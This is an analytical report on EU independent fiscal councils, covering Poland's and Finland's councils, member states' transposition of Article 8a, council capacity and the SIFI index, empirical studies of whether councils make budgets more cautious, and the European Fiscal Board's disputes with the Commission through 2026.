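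The council took a position on the deficit almost at once. Rada Fiskalna's *Komunikat po posiedzeniu Rady Fiskalnej w dniu 16 lutego 2026 roku* (2026) discussed an IMF report that put the 2025 deficit at about 7% of GDP and expected debt to reach 78% of GDP in 2031. The IMF wanted savings or extra revenue of at least 4% of GDP by 2030, about twice what the government's plans implied. The council did not formally adopt that figure, but it agreed that stabilising the debt should be the priority and that the measures announced so far might not be enough. It told politicians that keeping spending at its current level would require permanently higher revenue.

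The council's first test of comply or explain was its opinion on the government's economic assumptions for 2026–30. The finance minister replied on 10 July in *Wyjaśnienie Ministra Finansów do opinii Rady Fiskalnej o Wieloletnich założeniach makroekonomicznych* (Ministerstwo Finansów, 2026). The council had planned the opinion for May, so the reply came close to the two-month limit. The minister argued that the assumptions document contained every indicator the law requires, that specific tax and spending decisions belong in the yearly budgets, and that the ministry had added a scenario with higher oil prices because of the conflict in the Middle East.

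This is a proper explanation, since anyone can check it against the law, but it is narrow. A document can contain all the required indicators and still give parliament little idea of how the government will reduce the deficit.

In a second, more substantive exchange, the council criticised the use of the EU's escape clause for defence in Poland's own spending rule. The government replied on gov.pl that the council had overlooked how a separate Polish defence clause works, which has been part of the national spending rule since the 2024 budget. According to the government, the Polish clause is not meant to create extra room for defence spending, and its starting amount is tied to spending planned for 2023. On the EU clause, it said that by the council's logic, the Commission and the EU's finance ministers would also be misapplying the rules. The council therefore got a detailed public reply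 on a technical question, which Germany's board did not get in 2024.

None of this has visibly reduced Poland's deficit. The government's draft budget for 2027 forecasts a deficit of 7.1% of GDP, the same as in 2026, according to Notes from Poland, a news site. The government had earlier committed to reaching 3.7% by 2027. The council had existed for less than a year, and this is the first full draft budget it has to review, so it would be unfair to call the deficit its failure. But current policy is far from the council's advice.

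### Finland's proposed move

Finland already had a fiscal council inside its National Audit Office. In spring 2025 the finance ministry told the Commission that it wanted to give the role to the Finnish Economic Policy Council, a group of five academic economists attached to the VATT Institute for Economic Research. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that the new body would take over all the tasks in Article 8a. The audit office would keep only the evaluation of past macroeconomic forecasts.

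The government appoints the Economic Policy Council's members on a proposal from the finance ministry, which relies on suggestions from university economics departments. When Finland replied to the Commission, it had not yet discussed the council's resources or external evaluation. It planned to include the comply-or-explain principle in the correction mechanism of a new national fiscal rule and to decide later how the principle would apply to the council's other assessments.

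The EU IFI Network of fiscal councils objected while the plan was still a draft. Its *Statement on the draft government proposal on the management of public finances* (2025), published on 27 October, warned that the move must not reduce resources, functional autonomy or the capacity for independent oversight. The network accepted that the Economic Policy Council was independent in practice, but thought its financial, institutional and staff links to the finance ministry might weaken that independence. It called for full independence from the government and standards at least as high as those at the audit office. Sweden's council chose not to take a position.

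The network acknowledged that the reform was partly meant to clarify which institution does what. That is a reasonable aim, since two bodies with overlapping roles can confuse the public, and Grevesmühl also sees merit in a single stand-alone institution. Academic economists fit the directive's requirement for expertise in macroeconomics and public finances more obviously than auditors do.

But a council attached to a research institute with links to the finance ministry is not really stand-alone. The network's concern is stronger in Finland than it would be in many countries, because the finance ministry's economics department produces the forecast that Finland treats as independent. Under the proposal, the ministry would also propose the members of the body that checks the forecast. Statutory protection could make both arrangements work, but the council's budget and appointments would need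 to be well outside the ministry's control.

Article 8a offers only limited help with this. It bans instructions to the council and requires transparent appointments, but it lets a government choose the members. It also does not stop a state from replacing a stronger institution with a weaker one, as long as the new one meets the minimum requirements.

### What the other governments told the Commission

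The Commission sent governments a questionnaire in March 2025 and received most answers in April. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that its interim report on transposition relied mainly on information from governments. The replies on Article 8a ranged from a new law already in force to a statement that no change was necessary.

| State | Position on Article 8a in spring 2025 |
|---|---|
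| Belgium | Intended to amend two legal texts, without details or a timetable |
| Czechia | Planned amendments in 2026, after the deadline |
| Denmark | Considered its comply-or-explain clause too narrow and was studying further changes |
| Germany | Said its advisory board performed only part of the required tasks; changes in preparation |
| Greece | Planned a two-month limit for replies, access to more government databases and a staff ceiling of 26 instead of 20 |
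| Netherlands | Had a bill to protect the CPB from ministerial instructions and guarantee access to information |
| Slovenia | Had a new Fiscal Rules Act in force from 9 April |
| Spain | Considered its existing law sufficient |
| Sweden | Planned to amend several decrees but reported nothing on comply or explain |

For Article 8a, Belgium intended to amend a 1994 law and a 2013 agreement between the federal government and the regions. Its claim that its law needed no changes concerned Article 2, which contains the directive's definitions. Belgium may have kept part of its 2017 promise to change the law on its council, since the Commission's summary mentions a royal decree of May 2018 on the High Council of Finance. The 2025 plans don't show whether it did, because they concern a directive with new requirements.

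Spain's answer looks optimistic. Using information up to May 2024, *Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Revised Legal Framework State of Play* (Grevesmühl, 2025) found that virtually all states needed to act on some of the new provisions. Spain might be an exception because it had strengthened its comply-or-explain requirement in 2018, but the government's own answer is weak evidence of that.

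Greece planned to raise the legal limit on its fiscal council's staff to 26, although the council had only 13 employees and seven vacancies under the old limit. The government proposed renewable three-year contracts for specialists to help fill the posts.

### The councils' own verdict

The councils were less positive than their governments. In the network's summer 2025 survey, almost half believed that transposition had not yet begun. Some governments may have been preparing changes without telling their councils.

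The European Fiscal Board surveyed the councils again after the deadline and published the results on 7 April 2026. *Transposition of the revised national budgetary frameworks directive* (2026) reports that some states had made genuine efforts, while others had done the minimum or taken no measures. In some countries the government had still not published a draft, which councils blamed on political hesitation or bureaucratic delay. Some governments had properly consulted their councils, others had only informed them, and some councils learned of the changes when a bill reached parliament.

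The Board's announcement does not name the countries in each group, so readers cannot use it to check what a particular government told the Commission. The method also has a weakness, because the councils were judging laws about their own powers and budgets. A council that wants more staff has an interest in calling its government's effort minimal, while one that depends on the government for money might prefer to be polite. But the councils are well placed to know whether data arrives on time and whether ministers consulted them, and they have no obvious reason to claim falsely that a draft law is missing. Their answers are therefore better evidence of delay than of whether a new law meets the directive's standards.

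Grevesmühl said in February 2026 that the Commission had started to check national laws against the directive. He mentioned no infringement cases in his presentation. In April the Board urged the Commission and others to turn to enforcement, especially where measures were partial or unclear and where councils lacked access to information.

The Commission will find missing laws the easiest failure to prosecute, since it need only show that a state did not adopt provisions by the deadline. A case over inadequate resources would be much harder, because the Commission would have to persuade the Court that a particular council has too little money or too few people for its tasks, with no EU minimum to compare it with. The government could reply, as Germany does, that other institutions already do much of the council's work.

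## How national councils differ and whether they change budgets

The European Commission published its first report on councils' capacity under the amended directive in December 2025. It proposed no minimum standards, arguing that assessing capacity takes expert judgement about a council's independence, the range of its tasks and the quality of its work. The report is still useful for comparing councils, though much of it relies on what they told the Commission about themselves.

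### From a dozen councils to 32

The Commission counts around a dozen member states that had a fiscal council when the first EU legislation came in 2011, while Calmfors and Wren-Lewis list nine. Many of the newer councils date from the years just after the crisis legislation, which the Commission considers one cause of the increase.

The current total of 32 councils depends on the definition used. The Commission counts any institution that has at least one of the tasks in EU law and meets basic criteria for independence. Its count includes the Austrian Institute of Economic Research (WIFO), a non-profit association founded in 1927 that produces the growth forecast for Austria's budget. It excludes the parliamentary budget offices in Austria, Greece and Portugal, which do similar work but have no formal role under EU law.

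A council inside an audit office can draw on the office's reputation and has some protection from budget cuts, though the public may not recognise it as a separate watchdog.

The councils' tasks also differ. Only five produce the growth forecast used in the budget. Another 14 endorse the government's forecast, some of them through a committee, while those in Finland and France only assess it. About half endorse or assess the revenue and spending forecasts before parliament adopts the budget, and most have no full fiscal forecast of their own to compare them with. Slightly more than half do some analysis of long-term sustainability.

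### Money, staff and independence

| Feature | EU councils |
|---|---|
| Staff | Median 6.5; the middle half have between 4 and 20 |
| Economists and legal experts | Median 4 |
| Explicit legal ban on taking instructions | About half |
| Only a general reference to independence in law | About a third |
| Legal right to information | About three-quarters |
| Appearances in parliament in 2024 | At least four for about a third; no invitation for a quarter |
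| External evaluation | About two-thirds have never had one |

The median budget is about €900,000, but a council's budget is an imperfect guide to its capacity. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council had only €125,700 in 2024, according to the European Commission's fact sheets, and spent around 80% of it. It has six staff because the central bank employs them and provides the offices. Other councils have less capacity than their budgets would allow, because civil-service pay scales and slow recruitment leave posts empty. Three councils could not state a budget because a host institution pays their costs.

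Few states protect a council's funding by law. Malta links it to inflation, Latvia requires it to cover a certain number of activities, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances. Lane presents somewhat more favourable IMF data, in which 39% of EU councils have multiannual funding arrangements and 75% have enough staff for their tasks.

A council's legal right to information can be a poor guide to the access it gets. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council has a statutory right to information but sometimes struggles to get internal data and then relies on informal contacts. WIFO, which forecasts growth, has only a memorandum of understanding but reports full access. This may be partly because forecasting growth probably requires fewer sensitive documents than checking the ministry's budget figures.

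Austria's finance ministry publishes its answers to the Fiscal Advisory Council, but in 2024 the official reaction took more than two months and attracted no meaningful media attention. In Denmark and the Netherlands, by contrast, governments traditionally respond to the older councils, although they have no legal duty to do so.

### What the SIFI index measures

The Commission summarises councils' work in the Scope Index of Fiscal Institutions (SIFI), which runs from 0 to 100. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, list its six groups of tasks: monitoring fiscal rules, macroeconomic forecasting, budget forecasting and policy costing, assessing sustainability, promoting transparency, and making recommendations. The Commission weights these tasks by how intensively a council performs them and how strong its legal mandate is. A simplified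 version would be

$$\text{SIFI} = 100 \times \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k \, a_k \, m_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of a task, $a_k$ is how intensively the council performs it, and $m_k$ is the strength of the mandate, with $a_k$ and $m_k$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose every task has a weight of one-sixth, a mandate in law counts as 1, and voluntary work counts as 0.5. (These weights are invented for the example.) A small council monitors fiscal rules at full intensity and endorses the growth forecast at an intensity of 0.8, both under a legal mandate. It also makes recommendations voluntarily, at an intensity of 0.6. Its score is

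$$100 \times \frac{1 + 0.8 + (0.6 \times 0.5)}{6} = 35$$

A larger council with a legal mandate for all six tasks, each at an intensity of 0.7, would score 70. It would score the same even if its opinions were timid and nobody read them. If parliament wrote the small council's recommendations into the council's mandate, the council's score would rise from 35 to 40 without any change in its work.

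The Commission warns that its Scope Index of Fiscal Institutions (SIFI) does not measure independence, efficiency or effect on fiscal policy. *Measuring the fiscal governance instruments*, a study of EU states from 2004 to 2016, concludes that the index should be adjusted for independence.

Lane uses a different index, which scores each council on its tasks and instruments, its independence and accountability, and its communications. Of the 26 countries ranked, the Netherlands comes first, Slovenia second, Ireland fifth, Spain near the middle and Germany last. This is some evidence that a small council can have a strong design, but a strong design does not guarantee influence. Slovenia's government, for example, rejected its council's early findings.

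### Ireland's small council

The Commission names Ireland, Spain and Portugal among the countries whose councils quickly became strong actors in the fiscal debate. It counts Ireland's council among the smaller ones, and the €800,000 a year that Irish law gave that council in 2017 is less than a tenth of the 2024 budget of Spain's council, AIReF.

Ireland publicly advertises vacancies on its fiscal council. A selection committee that includes the council's current chair and an outside stakeholder then draws up a shortlist. In many other countries, the finance ministry strongly influences nominations. External evaluators also review the Irish council at regular intervals, and the council does some work on long-term sustainability, which mostly larger councils take on.

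The fixed sum in Irish law may be weaker protection than it seems, because the Commission's 2025 report does not list Ireland among the states that legally protect stable funding. An amount fixed in law is harder to cut unnoticed, but the council gradually loses purchasing power unless the law also adjusts the amount for inflation.

Ireland's experience suggests that a council can be heard without dozens of staff, but it doesn't show that open appointments explain the council's standing. All three countries the Commission cites had recently needed outside financial help, so their voters and press had good reason to pay attention to a new fiscal council. The Commission was also judging the councils' place in public debate, and it did not estimate how much they changed budgets.

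Size matters for the smallest councils. Small councils rarely have a communications specialist, and those without a social media account also tend to hold fewer press conferences. A council with one economist can't easily prepare its own projection and explain it to the public at the same time. Ireland's experience suggests that a handful of competent staff may be enough for a council to monitor a single national budget. Once a council has that many, access to information and credible appointments probably matter more than additional staff.

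### Do councils make budget forecasts more cautious?

Beetsma and colleagues studied the budget plans that 27 EU countries sent to Brussels, comparing each year's forecast with the result published the year after. If a government forecasts a deficit of 2.0% of GDP and the first published figure is 2.6%, the error is −0.6 points. A positive error means the budget turned out better than planned.

Their estimates for councils use 432 observations from 2000 to 2018. The estimates that distinguish councils by their role in forecasting use 378 observations, ending in 2016. The estimates account for, among other things, the error in the growth forecast, debt, fiscal rules, the previous year's budget error and changes of government.

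| Council and outcome | Estimate, % of GDP | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any council: budget balance | 0.585 | 0.195 | 0.20 to 0.97 |
| Council that produces or assesses the growth forecast: balance | 0.217 | 0.180 | −0.14 to 0.57 |
| The same, with high media impact: balance | 0.525 | 0.186 | 0.16 to 0.89 |
| Any council: revenue | 0.401 | 0.221 | −0.03 to 0.83 |
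| Any council: spending | −0.157 | 0.268 | −0.68 to 0.37 |

In a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion, the main estimate implies that the budget outcome relative to plan is about €6 billion better with a council than the model would otherwise predict. The interval runs from about €2 billion to almost €10 billion.

In the other rows, a council that produces or assesses the growth forecast has no clear effect unless it also has high media impact, although EU law requires this forecasting work in the euro area. The effect on revenue is only borderline significant, and there is no detectable effect on spending. Having a council also has no significant effect when the errors are split further to separate revisions of past data from growth in revenue and spending.

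The result on media impact fits the theory that councils work through publicity, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. Media impact may also partly result from success, since journalists have more reason to cover a council that has just forced a minister to change a forecast.

A better result than planned does not always mean a better forecast. Across all countries, the average budget error was only −0.06% of GDP. Greece was too optimistic by about 2% of GDP on average, while Luxembourg was too pessimistic by about 1.75%. The same shift towards caution would have made Greece's forecasts more accurate and Luxembourg's less so. (This near-zero average is compatible with the optimism that Larch and colleagues found, because they looked at growth forecasts made three years ahead, and governments' plans become more ambitious the further ahead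 they look.)

The most serious weakness is that the estimates for councils omit country effects, which would compare each country with itself before and after it created a council. The authors left them out because the data on councils change little over time, and they warn that permanent differences between countries may explain part of the result.

A cautious country with a council might beat its forecasts by 0.5% of GDP every year because its ministry likes to keep a reserve, while a less cautious country without a council misses its forecasts by 0.1%. Comparing the two would show an apparent council effect of 0.6 points, about the size of the paper's main estimate, even if the council did nothing.

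The results show signs of this problem. Removing country effects changed the estimated effect of debt from positive to negative, and both estimates were statistically significant. Adding the council variable then raised the share of variation the model explains from 42% to only 43%. According to Lane, the version published in 2023 also includes year effects but no country effects.

Beetsma and colleagues recommend that councils produce the growth forecast rather than endorse the ministry's. They argue that a council will hesitate to reject a forecast outright, which leaves the ministry some room for optimism, and that making forecasts gives a council expertise for its other work. This is plausible, and the paper finds that when growth is 1 point higher than forecast, the balance improves by roughly a quarter of a point relative to the plan. But its estimates for councils combine those that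 produce forecasts with those that assess them, so they can't show which arrangement is better.

### Do councils reduce deficits?

Capraru, Georgescu and Sprincean (2020), in *An evaluation of IFIs impact on EU countries budget deficits*, used data from 2000 to 2019 and found smaller budget deficits in countries with a council. The result held in old and new member states and both inside and outside the euro area. They also found that councils can help reduce deficits during banking crises.

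A later study by the same authors, published in 2022, covers 27 countries and controls for growth, debt, inflation, unemployment and a fiscal-rules index, according to Lane's summary. Its design is stronger than that of Beetsma and colleagues because it includes country and year effects, so a permanently cautious finance ministry cannot produce the result on its own. Lane charts the estimated effects on a scale from 0.5% to 0.9% of GDP, for both the ordinary budget balance and a version that removes interest payments and the effects of the business cycle. The estimates therefore seem to lie in that range, or €5–9 billion in the €1,000 billion economy.

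That is a large effect for bodies that typically have six or seven staff. It may be larger still in the long run, because the study uses a dynamic model, in which this year's balance depends partly on last year's. If half of any improvement carried over from one year to the next (a made-up figure), an immediate gain of 0.6% of GDP would eventually become

$$\frac{0.6}{1 - 0.5} = 1.2\%$$

of GDP. A council might achieve this if it changed how an entire government prepares budgets, but it seems more likely that the estimate also picks up other reforms.

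The fiscal-rules index only partly solves this problem. Its scores depend on who monitors and enforces a rule, and an independent monitor gets one of the top scores. Creating a council can therefore raise the index, which makes it hard to separate the council's effect from the rule's.

### Do councils restrain budgets in a boom?

Fiscal policy is procyclical if a government loosens its budget in a boom and tightens it in a slump. Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis (2024), in *Do fiscal councils reduce fiscal policy procyclicality?*, examined this in 35 advanced economies from 1990 to 2020. They measured fiscal policy by the cyclically adjusted primary balance, which excludes interest payments and the effects of the business cycle. It covers taxes as well as spending, so a tax cut in a boom also counts as loosening.

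Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis (2022) found in *The reform of the EU fiscal framework* that governments without a fiscal council loosened their budgets when the output gap rose. Where a council had a broad remit, strong independence and accountability, or adequate resources, the budget balance improved slightly instead. Having parliament rather than the government appoint the council's members also helped.

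The amounts are modest. Lane's chart of the EU results, which come from a model with country and year effects, has a scale from −0.20 to 0.15 points of GDP for a 1% rise in the output gap. At that scale, a government without a council would loosen its budget by no more than about €2 billion in a €1,000 billion economy. It could still do damage by repeating this through several boom years, as Ireland and Spain did before 2008.

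Their 2022 summary also covers fiscal adjustments, which are sustained efforts to reduce a deficit. A council with a broad remit raised the probability that a government would start one by about 9%, and the probability that it would succeed by about 14%. For strong independence and accountability, the figures were about 8% and 7%. But the researchers tested several features of councils against several outcomes, and running more tests makes it more likely that a few results look significant by chance.

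### Why these estimates may not show causes

All three papers found favourable effects, and none found that councils make budgets worse. However, the councils arrived at the same time as other pressures on governments. The EU tightened its fiscal rules between 2011 and 2013, moved the deadline for budget plans from autumn to April, and gave itself more opportunities to object. Investors had also become much less willing to lend to weak states.

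Year effects control for whatever affected every country equally in a given year, but not for pressures that were stronger in some countries. Ireland promised to create its council in the same agreement that gave it emergency loans, and its lenders also wanted a smaller deficit. If the deficit then fell, a statistical model's estimate of the council's effect could include the reduction the lenders had demanded. Country effects don't solve this either, because the council and the pressure began at the same time.

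Beetsma and colleagues found that before 2010, a budget error in one year strongly predicted another the next year, but in the following decade it no longer did. They suggest that closer scrutiny of forecasts may have helped, but that the April deadline may also have pushed governments to prepare their policies earlier.

Governments that wanted fiscal discipline may also have created stronger councils. A finance minister who intends to reduce the deficit may welcome a critical council as an ally, while one who intends to spend before an election has good reason to keep the council small and uninformed. Good budgets and strong councils would then appear together even if the councils had no effect.

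Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis tried to deal with this in their analysis of successful adjustments. They gave more weight to countries that had a strong council despite observable features that made one unlikely, and to countries that lacked one despite features that made one likely. This makes the two groups more alike in measured features such as debt or growth, but it can't correct for a minister's private determination to cut the deficit, which no dataset records.

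The council variable is also crude. In its simplest form, it treats Germany's board and Spain's AIReF as the same. Slovenia's council existed in law before it had members, so researchers could reasonably choose different starting dates for it. With only 27 countries, a few such choices might change the estimates. In an earlier IMF paper, *Independent Fiscal Councils*, Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018) warned that the councils' impact was hard to assess because they were new and varied, and called their own statistical evidence tentative.

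Several of the researchers had professional ties to the institutions they studied. Beetsma was a member of the European Fiscal Board, and two of his co-authors were in its secretariat. Romania's fiscal council published the 2020 paper on deficits, and Tagkalakis sat on the scientific committee of Greece's parliamentary budget office. People in these jobs know the data well, and their ties are no reason to dismiss their results, but more work from economists without such ties would be useful.

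In the winter survey for the EU IFI Network's *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026), just over a quarter of councils thought their country was likely to comply fully with its 2026 spending target. This doesn't refute the studies, since budgets might have been worse without councils, but it suggests that any effect is too small to ensure compliance when governments face pressure to spend more on defence.

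It seems more likely than not that a well-designed council makes budgets somewhat more cautious. The evidence for the size of the effect is much weaker, and the true effect is probably smaller than the published estimates of more than half a per cent of GDP.

### Having a council and being obliged to have one

The effect of an EU mandate is different from the effect of a council, because some states would have created a good council anyway and others may respond to the mandate by creating one that does little in practice.

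Suppose the EU obliges ten states to have a council. Three would have created an effective one without the duty, four create an effective one because of it, and three create one that nobody listens to. If an effective council improves the budget balance by 0.6% of GDP, the average effect of the duty across the ten states is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.6}{10} = 0.24\%$$

of GDP, less than half the effect of an effective council.

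None of the studies above isolates this effect. The closest evidence is Capraru and colleagues' finding that councils played a larger role in countries that had created theirs before 2013, the year of the deadline in Regulation 473/2013. This is consistent with voluntary councils working better than obligatory ones. But the older councils had also had more time to build a reputation, and not all of them were fully voluntary, since Ireland had promised its lenders that it would create one.

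Chrysanthakopoulos and Tagkalakis, by contrast, found that councils reduced procyclicality particularly in the EU and the euro area and after the financial crisis, where and when most councils were set up under a legal duty. Both findings can be true, because the earlier one concerns the size of deficits and this one concerns how budgets respond to the business cycle. The post-crisis years also include the older councils, so the good results in that period may not come from the legally required ones.

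Because the 2013 regulation bound only euro-area states, a better test would take countries that had no council beforehand and compare how budgets changed inside and outside the euro area. However, both groups would be small, and the debt crisis put more pressure on many euro-area governments than on the others. The amended directive of 2024 allows another test, but most states outside the euro area already had a council by then, so Poland would be almost the only new case.

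The evidence that the mandate led countries to create councils is much stronger. The number of councils rose sharply around the legal deadlines, and Poland had none until the requirement applied to it.

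## The European Fiscal Board

The European Fiscal Board consists of five part-time experts with a small secretariat in Brussels. National councils monitor governments, while the Board monitors how the Commission and the Council (here, the finance ministers) apply the EU's fiscal rules to those governments. It also advises on the overall direction of budgets in the euro area. It cannot instruct the national councils or overrule their opinions.

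### From the Five Presidents' Report to a Commission decision

In 2015 the presidents of the Commission, the European Council, the European Parliament, the European Central Bank and the Eurogroup (the euro area's finance ministers) published the Five Presidents' Report, a plan for the currency union. It proposed an advisory fiscal board to improve compliance with the rules, inform public debate and help coordinate national budgets more closely.

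Tesche sets out the principles attached to the proposal. The Board would coordinate the national councils and meet the same standards of independence. It would give opinions on governments' medium-term plans and draft budgets, and evaluate afterwards how the EU had applied its rules. The Commission would keep the power to decide, but would have to explain itself if it departed from the Board's advice.

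The Dutch and German finance ministers wanted a stronger institution. Jeroen Dijsselbloem of the Netherlands, who was also one of the five presidents, wanted a body outside the Commission that could judge draft budgets independently. Germany's Wolfgang Schäuble wanted to give such a body every task that required impartial judgement from the Commission. Both governments thought the Commission was too reluctant to enforce the rules.

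Because the Board would only advise, the Commission could create it alone, and did so through *Commission Decision (EU) 2015/1937* (2015). The decision dropped several of the five presidents' principles. It did not require the Commission to explain why it rejected advice, had the Board "cooperate" with national councils rather than coordinate them, and did not list opinions on individual draft budgets among the Board's tasks.

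The remaining tasks offered something to both sides of the euro-area debate. The Board would check whether the Commission applied the rules consistently, which appealed to Germany and the Netherlands. It would also advise on the euro area's fiscal stance (whether national budgets taken together stimulate or restrain the economy), which appealed to Italy and others that wanted countries with healthy finances to spend more.

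The second task is hard to carry out with national budgets. Suppose the euro area had two members and the Board recommended a combined stimulus of €10 billion. If the fiscal rules required the more indebted member to save €5 billion, the other would have to provide €15 billion, but no rule would oblige it to. Germany and the Netherlands feared that such advice would become a way to steer national budgets from the EU level. Buti, an economist whom Tesche quotes, thinks that when the overall fiscal stance was broadly acceptable, its distribution between countries was wrong.

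### What changed in 2024

When the EU reformed its fiscal rules, the Commission replaced the Board's legal basis with the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2115* (2024).

| Feature | 2015 decision | 2024 decision |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the Board advises | The Commission, on the euro area | The Commission and the Council |
| Main tasks | Evaluate how the EU applies its rules; advise on the fiscal stance; suggest reforms | The same, but the evaluation must be "timely" |
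| Who may request further advice | The Commission president | The Commission or the Council |
| Appointments | By the Commission; for three of the five seats it consulted national councils, the ECB and a Eurogroup working group | By the Commission, after it consults the European Parliament and the Council on all five |
| Term | Three years, renewable once | Three years, renewable once |
| Secretariat | Attached to the Commission, instructions only from the Board | The same; the Commission appoints its head after consulting the chair |
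| Access to documents | A memorandum with the Commission's services | The same, plus equivalent arrangements with the Council |
| Publication | An annual report with summaries of advice | All reports and advice |

The changes to who can request advice and how much of it is published are probably the most useful. Under the 2015 decision, the Commission president could ask for advice, and the Board only had to publish a summary. Now the Council can ask for an opinion that the Commission might not want, and the public can read the full text. The advice can cover whether to extend the general escape clause, which suspends the normal spending limits for all states in a severe downturn.

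The Board's tasks also have a firmer legal basis. They now appear in Article 24 of Regulation 2024/1263, as the Board notes on its website, and the Commission can't change that regulation alone. The Commission could still rewrite the provisions on appointments, the secretariat and documents, which appear only in its own decision.

The Board's access to documents remains a weak point. The preamble to the 2024 decision says the new fiscal rules rely on such access, but the decision provides only for a memorandum. Tesche noted that the earlier memorandum was not public and assumed that the Commission could cancel it. Spain's AIReF could go to court over information because it had a statutory right to it, but the Board has no comparable right.

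The Commission's control over appointments has mattered in practice. The first chair, the Danish economist Niels Thygesen, began his second three-year term in October 2019 but was still presenting reports as chair in October 2024. Presumably he could stay because the Commission could amend the decision that limited his term. His Board's membership ended in 2024, and the Commission did not appoint the next Board until 16 April 2025. The Board therefore seems to have had no members for more than three months, just as the new fiscal rules came into use.

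The European Parliament's economic committee backed the new chair, Pieter Hasekamp, by 41 votes to 5, according to Agence Europe's *Dutchman Pieter Hasekamp appointed Chair of European Fiscal Board*. Hasekamp also directs the CPB, one of the two Dutch fiscal councils. Another member, George Kopits, was the founding chair of Hungary's fiscal council. The Board therefore has direct experience of national councils, but Hasekamp's role at the CPB creates a potential conflict of interest when the Board judges how the Commission treats the Netherlands. The decision makes the other members responsible for dealing with a conflict involving the chair.

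### Did the Commission create a watchdog it could control?

Tesche argues that by setting up a board of respected experts itself, the Commission could meet the demand for a watchdog while keeping the board dependent on the Commission's money, staff and information. During the euro crisis, governments had given new powers to bodies outside the Commission, such as the euro area's rescue fund, and Dijsselbloem and Schäuble's proposals threatened to continue that trend.

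Much of the evidence on the Board's independence concerns its resources. In 2017 the Commission provided the Board's budget of €0.7 million. The Board's secretariat is a unit of the Commission's central administration, and officials who work there may later want other Commission jobs. The Board also relied on calculations by the Commission's economics department. When the European Court of Auditors surveyed national councils for its 2019 review, 53% thought the Board had only limited independence and 47% thought it fully independent.

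Tesche adds that the Board supported a central budget for the euro area, a long-standing aim of the Commission. This is weaker evidence, since economists can favour a central budget without pressure from the Commission.

His account of the motive is plausible but hard to confirm. The Commission could also create an advisory body quickly by its own decision, whereas Schäuble's plan would have required governments to agree on moving powers between institutions.

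The argument about control is also hard to test against the Board's reports. In 2018 the Board criticised the Commission for interpreting the rules at its discretion and making ineffective recommendations. Tesche thinks this was probably a strategic move to win the trust of national councils. But if the Board's silence is evidence of control and its criticism is only strategy, no report it publishes could count against the theory. Tesche partly accepts this, concluding that the 2018 report shows nothing about the Board's independence. A better test is whether the Board opposes the Commission on decisions that matter to the Commission, and whether the Commission then has to respond.

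### The 2019 review

In 2019 Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker asked the Board to review the six-pack and two-pack laws. No president had used the power to request advice before. The Board published its review that September, and the Commission published its own in February 2020, drawing on the Board's recommendations.

The Board had already outlined a reform in its 2018 annual report. It wanted a medium-term debt ceiling of 60% of GDP, a working rule for reducing debt above that level, stronger sanctions, a simpler yearly timetable and a single escape clause. When Thygesen presented the review to finance ministers in Helsinki, they broadly supported simpler rules but didn't want to reopen the legislation. France's Bruno Le Maire warned of a long and difficult debate.

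Tesche concludes that the Commission used the Board to find out what governments would accept before it launched its own consultation, and the timing supports him. But the Board also described experience with the fiscal framework, which the Commission ran, as "at best mixed". The Commission could choose when to ask for advice, but the episode does not show that it could control the Board's conclusions.

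### Criticism of the new rules

The Board's reports since 2025 are a stronger test, because in them the Board criticises the Commission's decisions while the Commission is still making them. Tesche had described the Board as mostly reviewing the previous year, which allowed the Commission to dismiss its criticism as hindsight.

The Board's first complaint was that governments drew up their initial multi-year plans in secretive bilateral talks with the Commission. In its October annual report, the European Fiscal Board (2025) warned that this could undermine joint supervision and make the rules less predictable. The national councils had only a limited formal role. Hasekamp later told the Portuguese newspaper ECO, in *Portugal encontra-se numa boa posição para absorver estes choques*, that outsiders, including those councils, found it very hard to follow why a plan's assumptions were credible.

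The same annual report found a "fiscal surveillance gap" in 2024. The economy was doing reasonably well, but budgets improved less than forecast because governments used unexpected revenue and the savings from expiring energy support for other current spending. Attention in Brussels had shifted to introducing the new rules.

The next dispute was over the labels the Commission gives to draft budgets. In November 2025 it found 12 of 17 euro-area drafts compliant, according to Parapolitika, a Greek news site. The European Fiscal Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026), published in March, called the Commission's approach "mechanical" and found the labels hard to interpret without further explanation. ECO asked Hasekamp how a country with debt above 100% of GDP and a deficit above 5% could comply. He replied that the Commission looked only at whether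 spending was reasonably close to the agreed path.

The Board also saw early signs that some governments were raising their spending paths when growth was better than expected and lowering them when it was worse, which a fixed path is supposed to prevent.

The Board and the Commission disagreed most sharply about exceptions. By June 2026, 17 states had activated the national escape clause for defence, the one Germany uses. It allowed extra spending of up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2026 to 2028. The Board had accepted this conditionally because it saw a clear emergency, but it thought the Commission interpreted the clause too broadly.

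In June 2026, after the war in the Middle East had raised energy prices, the Commission proposed letting those states use part of the leeway for the energy transition, up to 0.6% of GDP over the three years. The European Fiscal Board (2026) opposed this about a week later. It feared a repeat of 2022–23, when governments kept broad energy support long after prices had returned to normal. It wanted governments to offset any new help with savings or extra revenue.

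Exceptions matter because the control account, the EU's running record of deviations from the spending path, excludes deviations covered by an escape clause. The European Commission (2026) explains that if a state's budget is not close to balance and certain other conditions apply, overspending by more than 0.3% of GDP in a year, or 0.6% in total, should lead to a report that can open an excessive deficit procedure.

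Suppose a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion exceeds its path by €12 billion, of which €8 billion is exempt defence spending. The account records the other €4 billion, or 0.4% of GDP, and the Commission should write a report. If the wider clause also exempts €2 billion of energy investment, the account records only 0.2% of GDP and no report is due, although the government has spent the same amount.

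In September 2026 the Board brought these complaints together in its latest report on the national plans. Income Magazine's *Consiliul Fiscal European*, a Romanian article based on Reuters, summarises the report's findings. Governments that miss their agreed path are supposed to explain why or face a procedure, but the Board found no comply-or-explain statements and only one new excessive deficit procedure, against Bulgaria. Budgets improved less than planned in 2025 even though growth was better than expected, and EU debt rose from 81% to 82% of GDP. The Board also criticised the calculation of the control account and the cursory checks on reforms that governments promised in return for longer adjustment periods.

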